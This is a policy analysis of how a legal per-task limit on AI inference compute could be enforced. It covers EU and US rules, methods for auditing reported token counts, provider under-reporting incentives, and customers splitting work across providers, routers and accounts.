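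The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to the subject. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for assessments to consider how much inference compute a developer can reasonably foresee being available. Signatories must also choose "trigger points" during a model's life for lighter evaluations, and the code lists inference compute as one possible basis for these. A company could, for example, commit to new tests whenever it doubled the maximum length of a session. The company would choose the trigger level itself, and reaching it would lead to tests of the model, not to a check on any customer's task. For full evaluations, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives adapting test-time compute as one example of the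 methods the code requires for bringing out a model's abilities.

American state laws focus on publication and reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Goemans and colleagues class both states' laws as rules on how developers build and release models. A provider could meet these duties while letting customers run sessions of any length.

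Article 93 is the only provision that comes close to giving the Commission power to impose a limit. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article doesn't mention token limits, but a cap on sessions could plausibly count as a measure to reduce risk if tests had shown that a model became dangerous above a certain budget. A provider could also offer such a cap during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission could make the offer binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

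A cap adopted this way would follow an investigation and cover only one provider's model. Customers could still use a competitor's model without that cap. The EU would need new legislation to set a general limit on compute per task.

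## Checking that reported token counts are true

A provider that enforced a per-task limit would rely on its own token counts. If it could record two million tokens for a session that used 2.5 million, the session could exceed a two-million-token limit undetected. Since 2025, researchers have designed several ways for outsiders to check these counts, mostly to protect customers from inflated bills. A regulator enforcing a limit would worry more about counts that are too low.

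### Why customers can't check the bill

Customers can at least roughly count the tokens in a visible answer, but they have to trust the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens. In the earlier invoice example, a request with 3,000 reasoning tokens cost 13.68 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the usage record listed 3,600 instead, the bill would be 2.4 cents higher and the customer would see the same answer.

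Hidden reasoning tokens often make up most of the bill. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four OpenAI reasoning models of the time and found 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer. Past usage gives customers little help in spotting a false count, because honest counts vary so widely. In ngrok's test, identical requests at medium effort used from 222 to 485 thinking tokens.

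Sun and colleagues describe two ways a provider could exploit this. In "naive" inflation, it reports tokens that the model never generated. In "adaptive" inflation, it pads the reasoning with useless tokens, such as repeated steps or irrelevant retrieved text, or tells the model to think in more steps than the problem needs. The customer overpays in both cases, but the count overstates computation only when the provider invented the tokens or pasted them in, since this takes little or no computation. Extra steps that the model did generate used computation, so a legal limit should count them.

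### Three audits for inflated counts

*CoIn*, short for "Counting the Invisible" (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lets an auditor check hidden reasoning without reading most of it.

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, using software the auditor has chosen.
2. It converts each token's embeddings into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. It then hashes these codes together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one code remains. The provider gives this final code to the auditor, which commits it to that exact set of tokens.
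3. If a customer challenges the bill, the auditor requests the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, plus enough of the other hashes to recalculate the final code. A mismatch suggests that the provider has made up tokens.
4. Two small neural networks then judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the first blocks fail, the auditor tries others, and it flags the provider only if none of them pass.

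The hashes are meant to detect false counts, and the relevance check is meant to detect padding. In tests on reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1, CoIn caught up to 94.7% of inflated records with three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. When only 10% of the tokens were fabricated, it caught 40.1%, so modest padding would usually go undetected. The relevance check also rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, probably because genuine reasoning includes dead ends unrelated to the final answer. CoIn needs the provider's cooperation throughout.

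PALACE requires much less from the provider, which only has to supply sample prompts, reasoning and answers for training. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Small language models are trained to read a prompt and its answer and predict how many reasoning tokens came between them. A routing program first sorts the prompt by subject, because mathematics and medicine need different amounts of reasoning. PALACE flags the reported count as possibly inflated if it is too far from the prediction.

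With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PALACE's predictions were within 33% of the true token count for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of programming tasks. Individual errors partly cancelled out, so the predicted total for each subject was only 5% to 17% off. The method is therefore more useful for checking a month's bill than a single request. Even a perfect predictor would miss some counts, because no single prediction is within 33% of both 222 and 485, the two extremes in ngrok's test.

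The third audit deals with visible text. The same words can correspond to different sequences of tokens, and a provider could claim a longer sequence than the model produced. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, give the example of "Tangier, Morocco", which a model might write in four tokens and a provider might bill as seven. Their auditor has access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. From these it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average for the same text, and updates a running score after each answer:

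new score = old score × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens)).

The score starts at 1, and λ is a small positive weight. An honest provider's reports are sometimes above the expected number and sometimes below, so on average the score doesn't change. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of a false accusation below 5%. For one small Llama model, λ was 0.07. If a provider added two tokens to every answer, the score would grow by 14% each time and pass 20 after 23 answers, ignoring random variation. In the experiments, the audit caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one. The auditor needs the text, so this method can't check hidden reasoning.

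All three teams tested their audits on dishonesty they simulated with open models, and none caught a real company inflating its bills. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can defeat all three audits because it supplies the evidence they depend on.

### How a legal limit reverses the incentive

A provider that charges by the token earns more if it overreports token counts. If a law limits a task to two million tokens, the provider also has a reason to underreport, so that a valuable customer can finish a task that exceeds the limit. Customers have reason to complain when they are overcharged, but those who want to exceed the limit benefit from a low count and would probably keep quiet about it.

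None of the three audits addresses under-reporting. CoIn checks that the tokens in the provider's record exist and are relevant, so a record that leaves out half a million genuine tokens could still pass. PALACE's predictions could in principle expose low counts, but they could miss a provider that reports 2.5 million tokens as two million, because that 20% understatement is well within the method's 33% margin. Wang and colleagues also trained PALACE on single questions instead of long agent sessions. In the statistical audit, under-reporting would make a provider look more honest. If each answer's count were two tokens too low, the score would shrink by 14% with each answer and never reach the threshold of 20. An auditor could reverse the sign in the formula to look for low counts, but this would work only for visible text.

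None of these studies covers a seller bound by a legal limit, so we have to infer such a seller's likely behaviour from how it charges.

**Pay-per-token sales.** In the earlier example, a session needs 2.5 million output tokens under a limit of two million. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, the full job would bring in $100 for output. A provider that obeyed the limit would stop the session and collect $80. A provider that finished the job but recorded and billed only two million tokens would also collect $80, and would not be paid for the other 500,000 tokens it generated. It might do this to keep an important customer, but doing so routinely would be expensive.

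The provider could instead bill the customer for 2.5 million tokens and report 2 million to the regulator. The invoice would then contradict the report, and the regulator could get the invoice from either the customer or the provider. To avoid this, the provider might recover the $20 through a separate fee or a higher negotiated rate. Inspectors could look for payments that don't match the recorded tokens, though private discounts and marketplace bills without token counts would make this harder.

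Invoices help least when a provider reports the correct token total but divides the tokens into tasks incorrectly. The provider could record the job as two sessions, one of two million tokens and one of 500,000, and still bill for every token and collect the full $100. Splitting the job this way is the most profitable of the options, so a regulator would need to check how providers group requests as carefully as it checked the counts.

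A subscriber who pays a flat rate of $200 a month pays the same whether a task uses 2 million tokens or 2.5 million. The provider therefore loses no revenue by under-reporting, and there is no invoice with a token count to check the report against.

The provider still has to pay for the extra computation, which is why it caps subscribers' use. That gives it a reason to stop very long tasks, but not to count their tokens accurately. It might accept the cost of a few long tasks to keep its product competitive, and a regulator would not learn from the customer or the accounts that the count was wrong. The regulator would need technical evidence of how much work the provider's computers had done.

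### Raw logs

The simplest evidence is the provider's own log of each session, including the hidden reasoning. An inspector with the full text and the model's tokeniser can count the tokens directly. The provider already generates this text, so the extra cost is mainly storage, security and inspectors' time. The method needs no new technology, but the law would have to require providers to keep the logs, which contain customers' private information and the providers' trade secrets.

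A provider could edit its logs before an inspection. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (January 2026) proposes a standard defence, which is to chain log entries together with hashes so that the operator can add entries but can't remove any unnoticed. Auditors can then confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log since its creation. They can't tell from the chain whether an entry was true to begin with, or whether the provider left a session out.

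Inspectors would also want to choose sessions that the provider couldn't predict. A regulator could borrow a method from *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which proposes a shared network of computers for running AI models. The operator must log its receipts by a deadline, and a public random number drawn after the deadline determines which jobs auditors will examine. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm the selection. An operator that wanted to falsify a record would have to do so before knowing whether anyone would check it.

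Signatures from several parties make it harder to omit a request. TokenProv is a protocol for agents that reach models through an intermediary. The agent's software, the intermediary and the provider sign each request as it passes between them. An auditor then matches every request that the provider accepted with exactly one receipt. Du, Feng and colleagues tested the protocol with five models of up to 14 billion parameters (*Where Did My Tokens Go?*, 2026). The protocol added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing while each request was running, and throughput stayed between 94% and 107% of normal. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent records in one set of tests.

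TokenProv works less well when the parties cooperate to deceive the auditor. The auditor accepted all 500 records in a test where the agent's software and the intermediary hid a call together, and all 500 in another where all three parties agreed on a false account. This weakness is minor in a billing system, where the customer wants an accurate record, but it would be serious under a legal limit, because customer and provider could both benefit from a missing call.

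Inspectors could look for missing work by comparing the token logs with the use of the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar audit for companies that rent out computing power. It calculates each customer's compute as

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators,

where accelerators are specialised AI chips and utilisation is the share of their peak speed that they actually achieve. The cloud company adds up the jobs and compares them with the accelerator-hours it billed. For a model provider, the regulator could compare this hardware estimate with the total implied by the token logs. The check would work for flat-rate subscriptions as well, because the chips have to do the work however the customer pays.

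Comparing reported token counts with accelerator utilisation would detect widespread under-reporting but not a single false session. Suppose a session on a model with 100 billion active parameters left 500,000 tokens unreported. Generating those tokens would take about 10^17 operations, or about 17 minutes on an accelerator that managed 10^14 operations a second while generating text. A provider with 100,000 accelerators has 2.4 million accelerator-hours available a day, so the extra 17 minutes would be much smaller than the error in the utilisation figure.

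### Re-running a sample of requests

An inspector can test a log entry by running the same model on the recorded prompt and reasoning to check whether it would plausibly have generated that reasoning. If the provider had cut a passage from the middle, the model might assign a low probability to the words after the cut. This check is usually quicker than generating the text again, because the model can process existing text all at once, as it does a prompt.

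Rerunning a prompt can't be relied on to reproduce the same response, because small rounding differences between chips can lead a model to choose a different token, after which the rest of the response may be completely different. *IMMACULATE*, an audit system (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026), instead makes a reference version of the model follow the recorded token choices, then compares its probabilities at each step with those from the original run. A substituted model produces much larger differences than rounding errors do. Customers don't have the model, so the provider has to run this comparison and prove the result, but a regulator with the model's weights could run it independently.

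Guo and colleagues save money by checking only a small random sample of requests. If an audit detects a share *d* of the false responses it examines, and the provider cheats on a share *a* of all requests, the number needed to catch the provider with 95% probability is

N = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *a* × *d*).

In their example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit detects only 1% of the false responses it examines. Auditing about 3,000 requests would then give about a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once. That is a very small share of the traffic for a service that handles billions of requests a day. Their prototype slowed the service by about 1%.

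A provider evading a legal limit might cheat much less often. Suppose one session in a thousand exceeds the limit and the provider under-reports all of those. With the same weak test, inspectors would need to sample about 300,000 sessions. With a test that caught every false record, they would need about 3,000, or 0.3% of a million daily sessions. They would have to sample sessions of every reported length, because a session with a falsely low count would look like an ordinary short one. They could save effort by concentrating on sessions that ran unusually long or used a lot of accelerator time for their reported length.

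Re-running can't reveal work that the provider never logged. If ten agents attempted a problem and the log contained only the successful attempt, that attempt would pass the test.

### Trusted execution environments

A regulator could check a provider's token counts by approving a counting program and having the provider run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where the machine's owner can't read or alter the running program. To confirm that the approved program was running, the regulator would send the machine a fresh random number. The hardware would return a statement containing that number and a hash of the program, signed with a key that the provider can't extract. This process is called attestation, and the random number prevents the provider from replaying an old reply. The regulator could then trust the totals that the program signed.

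The program would also need memory that the provider couldn't reset. Otherwise the provider could restore an earlier state and continue a session with a lower total. TokenProv's design requires such a safeguard, but Du and colleagues tested only a small part of the hardware protection. They kept the signing key in a protected area, which added 0.23 milliseconds per receipt, but did the token accounting outside it.

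Running a whole model with confidential computing can now be done with fairly little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), from ETH Zurich, reports a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in the lower figure, but the ETH Zurich result for the H100 suggests that it is plausible.

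Companies can already buy chips that support this kind of attestation, but Ansari rated attestation of the model as two to three years from deployment in governance. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Regulators would also have to trust the chip maker's keys and its protection against physical and software attacks.

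Attestation also doesn't cover machines outside the scheme. A provider could attest honest counts on 10,000 protected accelerators and do extra work for the same customer on others. The regulator would need an inventory of the provider's hardware and a way to confirm that customer work ran only on the protected accelerators.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a provider show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model or its hidden reasoning. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to the final hash in CoIn. After responding, it generates a proof that the recorded steps follow from those weights and the customer's request. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation and doesn't require trusting the provider's hardware.

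Generating the proof is the slow part, though it has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems now take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token, although they differ in model size and hardware. Where their designers report the model's normal running time for comparison, proving takes 10 to 1,000 times as long.

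For a large mixture-of-experts model, *Sable* (2026) reports that a system called FlashProve took 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token, using one H100 chip and 24 processor cores. At that rate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need 0.056 seconds per token. Proving the 2.5-million-token session would take

2,500,000 × 0.056 = 140,000 seconds,

or about 39 hours on the same equipment. The real figure would be higher, since the measurement used a context of only 1,024 tokens and long contexts need more attention work. That is too slow for every session but affordable for a random sample.

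Proofs that require less computation provide somewhat less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a full record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while generating an older type of proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model takes 388 seconds. The faster method's security depends on observed properties of neural networks instead of standard cryptographic assumptions. Song's system proves only random samples of the computation and lets the model run on normal production software, but one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model still took 450 seconds. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

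Proofs are less useful for enforcing a compute limit than for checking a bill. They show that a provider has a valid record of at least a certain amount of work, but enforcing a limit requires evidence that it did no more than that. Song states that the proof concerns whether the provider holds a valid record, not which chips did the work. A provider could run many attempts and prove only the one it reported, so a regulator would still need complete logs or a check on the chips.

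| Evidence | Added cost | Readiness in late 2026 | Main gap under a legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Storage, security and inspectors' time | Usable now where the law gives access | Work the provider never logged |
| Re-running a sample | Usually less than the original computation for each sampled request | Methods exist for inspectors with the weights and full text | Unlogged attempts |
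| Trusted execution | About 1–8% of throughput if well configured | Available on recent NVIDIA chips, but not on TPUs or Trainium | Work on other machines |
| Cryptographic proofs | About 10 to 1,000 times the original running time | Prototypes; practical at most for samples | Computation left out of the proof |

### What a regulator can do that a customer can't

Much of the research on audits tries to make up for the customer's lack of access. CoIn uses embeddings because the customer can't see the reasoning, and cryptographic proofs allow a check without the weights. Song notes that re-running a request works well for someone who has the weights, the full text and the random seed used to choose tokens, but customers of closed models never have them. A regulator could demand all three and re-run requests, which is simpler.

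European law already allows some of this, since the Commission's inspection powers under the AI Act extend to a model's weights. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite another precedent, the Act's Article 74(13), which lets authorities see the source code of high-risk AI systems once other tests have proved insufficient. Neither power requires providers to keep the hidden reasoning from every session, so a provider may have deleted the logs that inspectors need to count tokens. A per-task limit would need its own rule on which records providers must keep and for how long.

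A regulator can also combine evidence that no single customer has. Without warning, it can compare a provider's token logs with its accelerator use, its invoices and the records of several customers. To under-report on a large scale, a provider would have to falsify all of these consistently, probably with the knowledge of many employees. Penalties for false records and protection for whistleblowers would make under-reporting riskier.

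Small-scale cheating would still be hard to detect, especially for subscribers, whose payments don't depend on their token counts. Ansari also found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. For ordinary companies, the best current approach is to require complete logs, have inspectors re-run a random sample, and compare the total with the work done by the chips. Attestation could replace some of these inspections as more providers adopt suitable hardware.

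## Customers who use several accounts or providers

A customer who splits a task between providers could exceed the compute limit without any one provider's records showing it, because each provider counts only the work done through its own accounts. Inspectors could therefore confirm that every provider's token counts are accurate and still miss the excess.

### Three compliant records

Suppose a law limits each task to two million output tokens, and a software company's project needs 4.5 million. The company uses GPT-6.2 Astra for the design and the hardest modules, Claude Fable 5.2 for the rest of the code, and Gemini 4 Neon for tests and documentation. The charges below use the list prices from the earlier invoice example.

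| Provider | Output tokens | Share of the limit | Output charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 million | 80% | $64 |
| Anthropic | 1.5 million | 75% | $60 |
| Google | 1.4 million | 70% | $21 |
| Whole project | 4.5 million | 225% | $145 |

All three providers could enforce the limit perfectly, and the project would still use more than twice the legal amount. In general, a customer can use up to

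number of separately metered accounts × limit per task

before any meter stops the work. With four accounts at each of three providers, that comes to 24 million tokens.

Customers lose little by moving work between providers. A model can't use another company's encrypted reasoning, as LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* warns developers who use its software to connect to several providers. The new provider also has none of the conversation in its cache, so it has to process the whole history, which would cost about 80 cents for 100,000 tokens on Fable 5.2. The customer keeps the files and all the visible text, which is usually enough to continue.

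### Why ordinary customers use several providers

Splitting work this way is normal practice. *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 report by the monitoring software company Datadog, draws on records from more than a thousand of its customers. Over 70% of these organisations use three or more models, and the share using more than six has nearly doubled. These figures count models, so some organisations may buy all theirs from one company. Datadog's customers also use cloud services more than businesses in general.

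A survey by the venture capital firm a16z comes closer to counting providers. It found that 81% of chief information officers were using three or more model families in testing or production, up from 68% a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The sample was 100 executives at very large companies, and The Decoder notes that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Both sources suggest that most large organisations could already split a task between providers, but neither measures how often a single task uses more than one.

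Companies choose different models partly for cost. Datadog describes teams that use small models to extract and label information and a leading model to combine the results. Some products send one question to several models at once. For example, LiteLLM offers a "fusion" model in which a panel of models answers in parallel and a judge merges the answers. This is the parallel scaling described earlier. If the panel's models came from different companies, each provider would record only its own models' answers.

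Customers also use several accounts or providers for reliability. In March 2026, Datadog counted nearly 8.4 million rate-limit errors in its customers' calls to models, almost a third of all errors. Many customers therefore use software that switches models when a request fails. An example list in LiteLLM's documentation begins with two OpenAI models and ends with one from Anthropic. Hermes Agent, described in Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, first tries the customer's other access keys for the same provider. If the main model still fails, Hermes Agent can switch to a different provider mid-session.

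Such software could bypass a legal limit without anyone intending it. If a provider refused a request because the task had reached two million tokens, the customer's software would treat the refusal like any other error and send the request to the next provider on the list. A special error code wouldn't necessarily help, because LiteLLM's general fallback rule covers every error that its two specialised rules don't. Developers would have to change their software to recognise a legal stop and not send the request elsewhere.

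### What a routing service records

A routing service such as OpenRouter gives customers one connection to many models. OpenRouter selects the model if the customer hasn't named one, distributes requests between providers and tries alternatives after a failure. It switches between providers of the same model by default, but moves to a different model only if the customer has listed one.

The default method for distributing requests favours cheap providers, weighting each by

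1 ÷ price².

A provider that charges twice as much as another therefore receives a quarter as many requests. Suppose only these two are available, and a customer's agent generates 2.4 million tokens across requests of similar size. The cheaper provider would generate about 1.92 million tokens and the more expensive one about 480,000. Both would be under the two-million-token limit, and the customer might not know that two companies were involved.

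OpenRouter itself can see the whole job. For each response, it records any failed attempts, which provider served the response, how many reasoning tokens that provider reported, and the provider's own identifier for the response. One field groups the responses to a single request, and an optional session identifier groups many requests. An inspector could use these fields to add up a session's reasoning tokens across several providers, then check the figures against each provider's records.

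OpenRouter buys computation through its own accounts unless customers supply their own access keys, so the provider may know much less about the customer. A per-account limit at the provider would combine the work of thousands of unrelated people, and a per-request limit would not cover the total used in a session. The router is therefore the better place to enforce a limit on the traffic it handles, but its present controls aren't designed for that. OpenRouter describes its task budget as advisory, with no hard cap.

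Routers also complicate any rule about effort settings. When a model accepts a reasoning budget but no effort level, OpenRouter converts the requested effort level into a budget, set as a share of the response's maximum length (about 80% for high and 20% for low). A high-effort request with a 10,000-token maximum would allow about 8,000 reasoning tokens, and doubling the maximum would double the allowance at the same effort level.

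### One model, several sellers

A customer can also divide work between companies that sell the same model. Fable 5.2 is available from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operates, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which is Anthropic's own service with AWS billing.

| Route to Claude | Who manages usage limits | Who processes prompts |
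|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |

The three routes have separate capacity, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* says customers can run work on more than one and switch when one fails. This improves reliability, but a limit enforced separately on each route would let the same customer use three times as much of the same model.

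Even Anthropic's two routes have different controls. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Claude Platform on AWS follows Anthropic's standard schedule, but entry-level limits apply to each workspace, and accounts don't advance automatically to higher tiers. AWS also says Anthropic's spend limits are unavailable there and refers customers to AWS's billing controls. Anthropic could in principle combine its records from these two routes. Adding Bedrock's records would be harder, because AWS says it doesn't share customers' data with Anthropic.

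Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says that Anthropic operates the models on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft bills customers. Under its general rules for models on Foundry, Microsoft sets quotas per subscription, region and model, but not for a customer's organisation as a whole. A company with three subscriptions, each used in four regions, could therefore have 12 separate allowances for one model.

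### Budgets in the customer's own software

Only the customer's software always handles every request, whichever company receives it. Docker's *Budget* describes one such program, a tool for running agents that lets a user cap a session's cost, its total input and output tokens, or its working time. All agents in the session share one budget, even if they use models from different companies.

Docker explains that if each agent had its own allowance, a session could use the maximum many times over by creating more agents. Similarly, if a legal limit gave a full allowance to each provider, a customer could multiply its total by using more providers. With a shared allowance of two million tokens, the software company's project would have stopped before reaching half its planned output, whichever providers it used.

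Like the Agent SDK's spending limit, Docker's budget is off by default and restricts only customers who want it. A user can raise it by editing a line in a file, or get a fresh one by starting a new session. A model with no listed price, such as one on a private server, adds nothing to the cost total unless the user enters a price. A regulator could require companies to use such software and keep its records, which would help honest firms comply but couldn't stop anyone from running a second copy without the budget.

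### Identity checks

Some customers may deliberately evade per-task limits. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across several sessions and accounts.

Identity checks could connect accounts that belong to the same customer. All four vendors that Ansari examined can trace a request to an account, but Ansari distinguishes this from banks' "know your customer" checks. An email address and a payment card are enough to bill an account, but they don't establish who controls it. Under its privacy policy, Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances.

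Existing proposals for such checks concern companies that rent out large amounts of computing power for training. Their customers are few and easy to identify, and run long jobs. Ansari points out that inference providers handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Providers could verify each account once, rather than checking every request, and ask for stronger proof only when the account's usage became high enough to matter.

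To link a customer's accounts at different providers, the providers would need a common identifier, such as a company registration number. The law would also have to specify whether subsidiaries and contractors count as the same customer. Stolen access would remain a problem because a thief's requests would appear under the victim's verified name. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse has involved stolen business credentials.

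Ansari's ratings suggest that such measures would work less well against users with more resources. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms in the survey as adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state. Identity checks would make it harder to casually split work across accounts or providers, but they wouldn't define what counts as a single task.

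### Duties on intermediaries

A law could require routers and cloud platforms to keep session totals and enforce the limit themselves. Ansari considers platforms well placed to do this because they see every request sent through them, whichever model it goes to. Ten of the twenty mechanisms would be primary tools for a platform, compared with seven for a national regulator.

Some private contracts already contain rules that apply across sellers. Anthropic designates its strongest models as "Covered Models", and AWS (2026) confirms that these carry additional retention, safety review and access policies wherever customers buy them. A developer could add a token limit to those terms. Platforms can also impose their own conditions. Ansari reports that, for certain Claude models, Google's cloud platform logs prompts and responses for 60 days, whatever Anthropic's own retention practice.

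Separate limits at each seller would recreate the original problem, so the sellers of a model would have to share totals. Even then, the limit would cover only one developer's models and would not constrain the three-provider project. A customer could also avoid commercial routers by running an open-source router on its own infrastructure. OpenRouter names two, RouteLLM and LLMRouter. No outside company would then record the customer's use across providers, although each provider would still count its own part.

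### A shared task number

The task number discussed earlier could also let providers add their records together, if they all used the same number for a task. Programmers already use this technique to follow a job through many pieces of software, and OpenRouter's session identifier works similarly within one service. With a common standard, a request to any provider could include the number.

To stop a task at two million tokens, however, each provider would need to know how many tokens the others had counted. A central service could keep a live total, but every model request would then depend on it, and an outage could halt work across the industry. A simpler design would divide the allowance in advance. The customer would register the task, receive a permit for two million tokens and assign, say, 800,000 to OpenAI, 700,000 to Anthropic and 500,000 to Google. Each company would enforce its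 own share without contacting the others. If one share ran out, the customer could transfer unused tokens from another.

This would prevent the accidental excess that fallback software can cause, but a customer could still register the same project three times. Intermediaries may also be unable to check what customers tell them. For example, when customers declare that their own contract with a provider includes zero data retention, OpenRouter acts on the declaration without verifying it. A task number would also rely on the customer's word unless it were backed by random inspections and penalties.

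### Pooled reporting and the comparison with banks

Instead of coordinating in advance, providers could report large sessions to a regulator, which would look for sessions that belonged together. The reporting threshold would have to be well below the legal limit. In the example, a two-million-token threshold would produce no reports at all. If a task exceeds the limit *L* and the customer divides it between *n* accounts, at least one account must use more than

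*L* ÷ *n*.

Dividing a limit of two million tokens among three accounts gives a reporting threshold of about 667,000. That threshold would catch all three parts of the project and guarantee at least one report on any task over the limit that is split three ways. The regulator could then ask the other providers about the same customer. For ten accounts, the threshold would have to fall to 200,000 tokens, and the regulator would receive many more reports about ordinary work.

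Anti-money-laundering rules are the obvious model, because national financial intelligence units can combine reports from several banks. Ansari considers this system a closer precedent than drug-safety monitoring or aviation incident reporting. It covers more than 200 jurisdictions and shows that private companies can check customers and report on transactions at enormous scale. It took about thirty years to build, and Ansari argues that it handles cross-border transfers only because countries created shared institutions, including the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards. A national scheme for AI would have no comparable way to obtain records from a foreign provider.

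The comparison with banking fails in at least two respects. Banks can convert currencies into a common unit at published rates, but no public rate converts one model's tokens into another's. A transfer between banks also leaves a record at both, whereas when a customer moves a project from one AI provider to another, nothing passes between the two companies, and neither has to learn that the customer uses the other.

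Intent would also be harder to prove. Some countries make it an offence to split a cash deposit to avoid a report, and prosecutors can argue that the customer had no other reason to split it. A company that splits an AI project can cite price, quality or an outage as its reason, often truthfully.

Reports would also arrive after the work was done, so pooled reporting suits a trigger or a duty to declare better than a ceiling. It could reveal a customer who regularly runs very large projects across several providers, but it couldn't stop the first of those projects.

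### What it takes to join requests

A token count reveals little about a customer. In the example, Anthropic's record of 1.5 million tokens wouldn't show whether the customer was rewriting a payroll system or designing a game. A regulator that received only session totals would learn less than a bank learns from a card payment, because the bank's record includes the shop's name.

Grouping records into tasks takes more information than the customer's identity. With identity alone, a regulator could only add up everything an organisation did, including unrelated jobs. The times of requests would help to separate those jobs, but could also expose confidential work. For example, a law firm whose usage rises sharply every night for two weeks may be preparing a merger. Comparing the content of requests would be the most accurate method and by far the most intrusive, since it would show what people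 asked and which documents they supplied.

Safety staff at AI companies face a similar problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they might indicate an attack. To detect that pattern, the provider has to keep or process more than one conversation.

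### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Many businesses have contracts that prevent this. Under zero data retention, a provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible API customers, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, according to Ansari.

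Zero data retention needn't prevent a limit based on counts, since a provider can delete the text and keep the totals for billing. OpenRouter already lets customers keep their prompts out of storage, but it won't delete their activity logs. Zero retention does conflict with verifying the totals, because inspectors need the text to recount tokens or re-run requests.

Providers have begun to make exceptions for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable 5 and its successors on every platform that sells them. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic said it expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for internal work. Google introduced a narrower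 exception on 18 October 2026. According to OpenRouter's account of the rules for Google's cloud, Google doesn't keep prompts by default, but may store for up to 90 days those that its safety software flags.

Two newer systems are meant to link requests without giving the provider the text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August 2026, automatically analyses related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep the data in the customer's cloud account while automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic.

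A similar system could calculate a task's total and send the regulator one number. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. That works well if a thief is using the customer's credentials, but if the customer is exceeding a legal limit, the alert goes to the violator. OpenAI's design is closer to what a regulator needs, because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it. Each system links only the requests that its own company's models handle, so neither would have connected the three parts of the example project.

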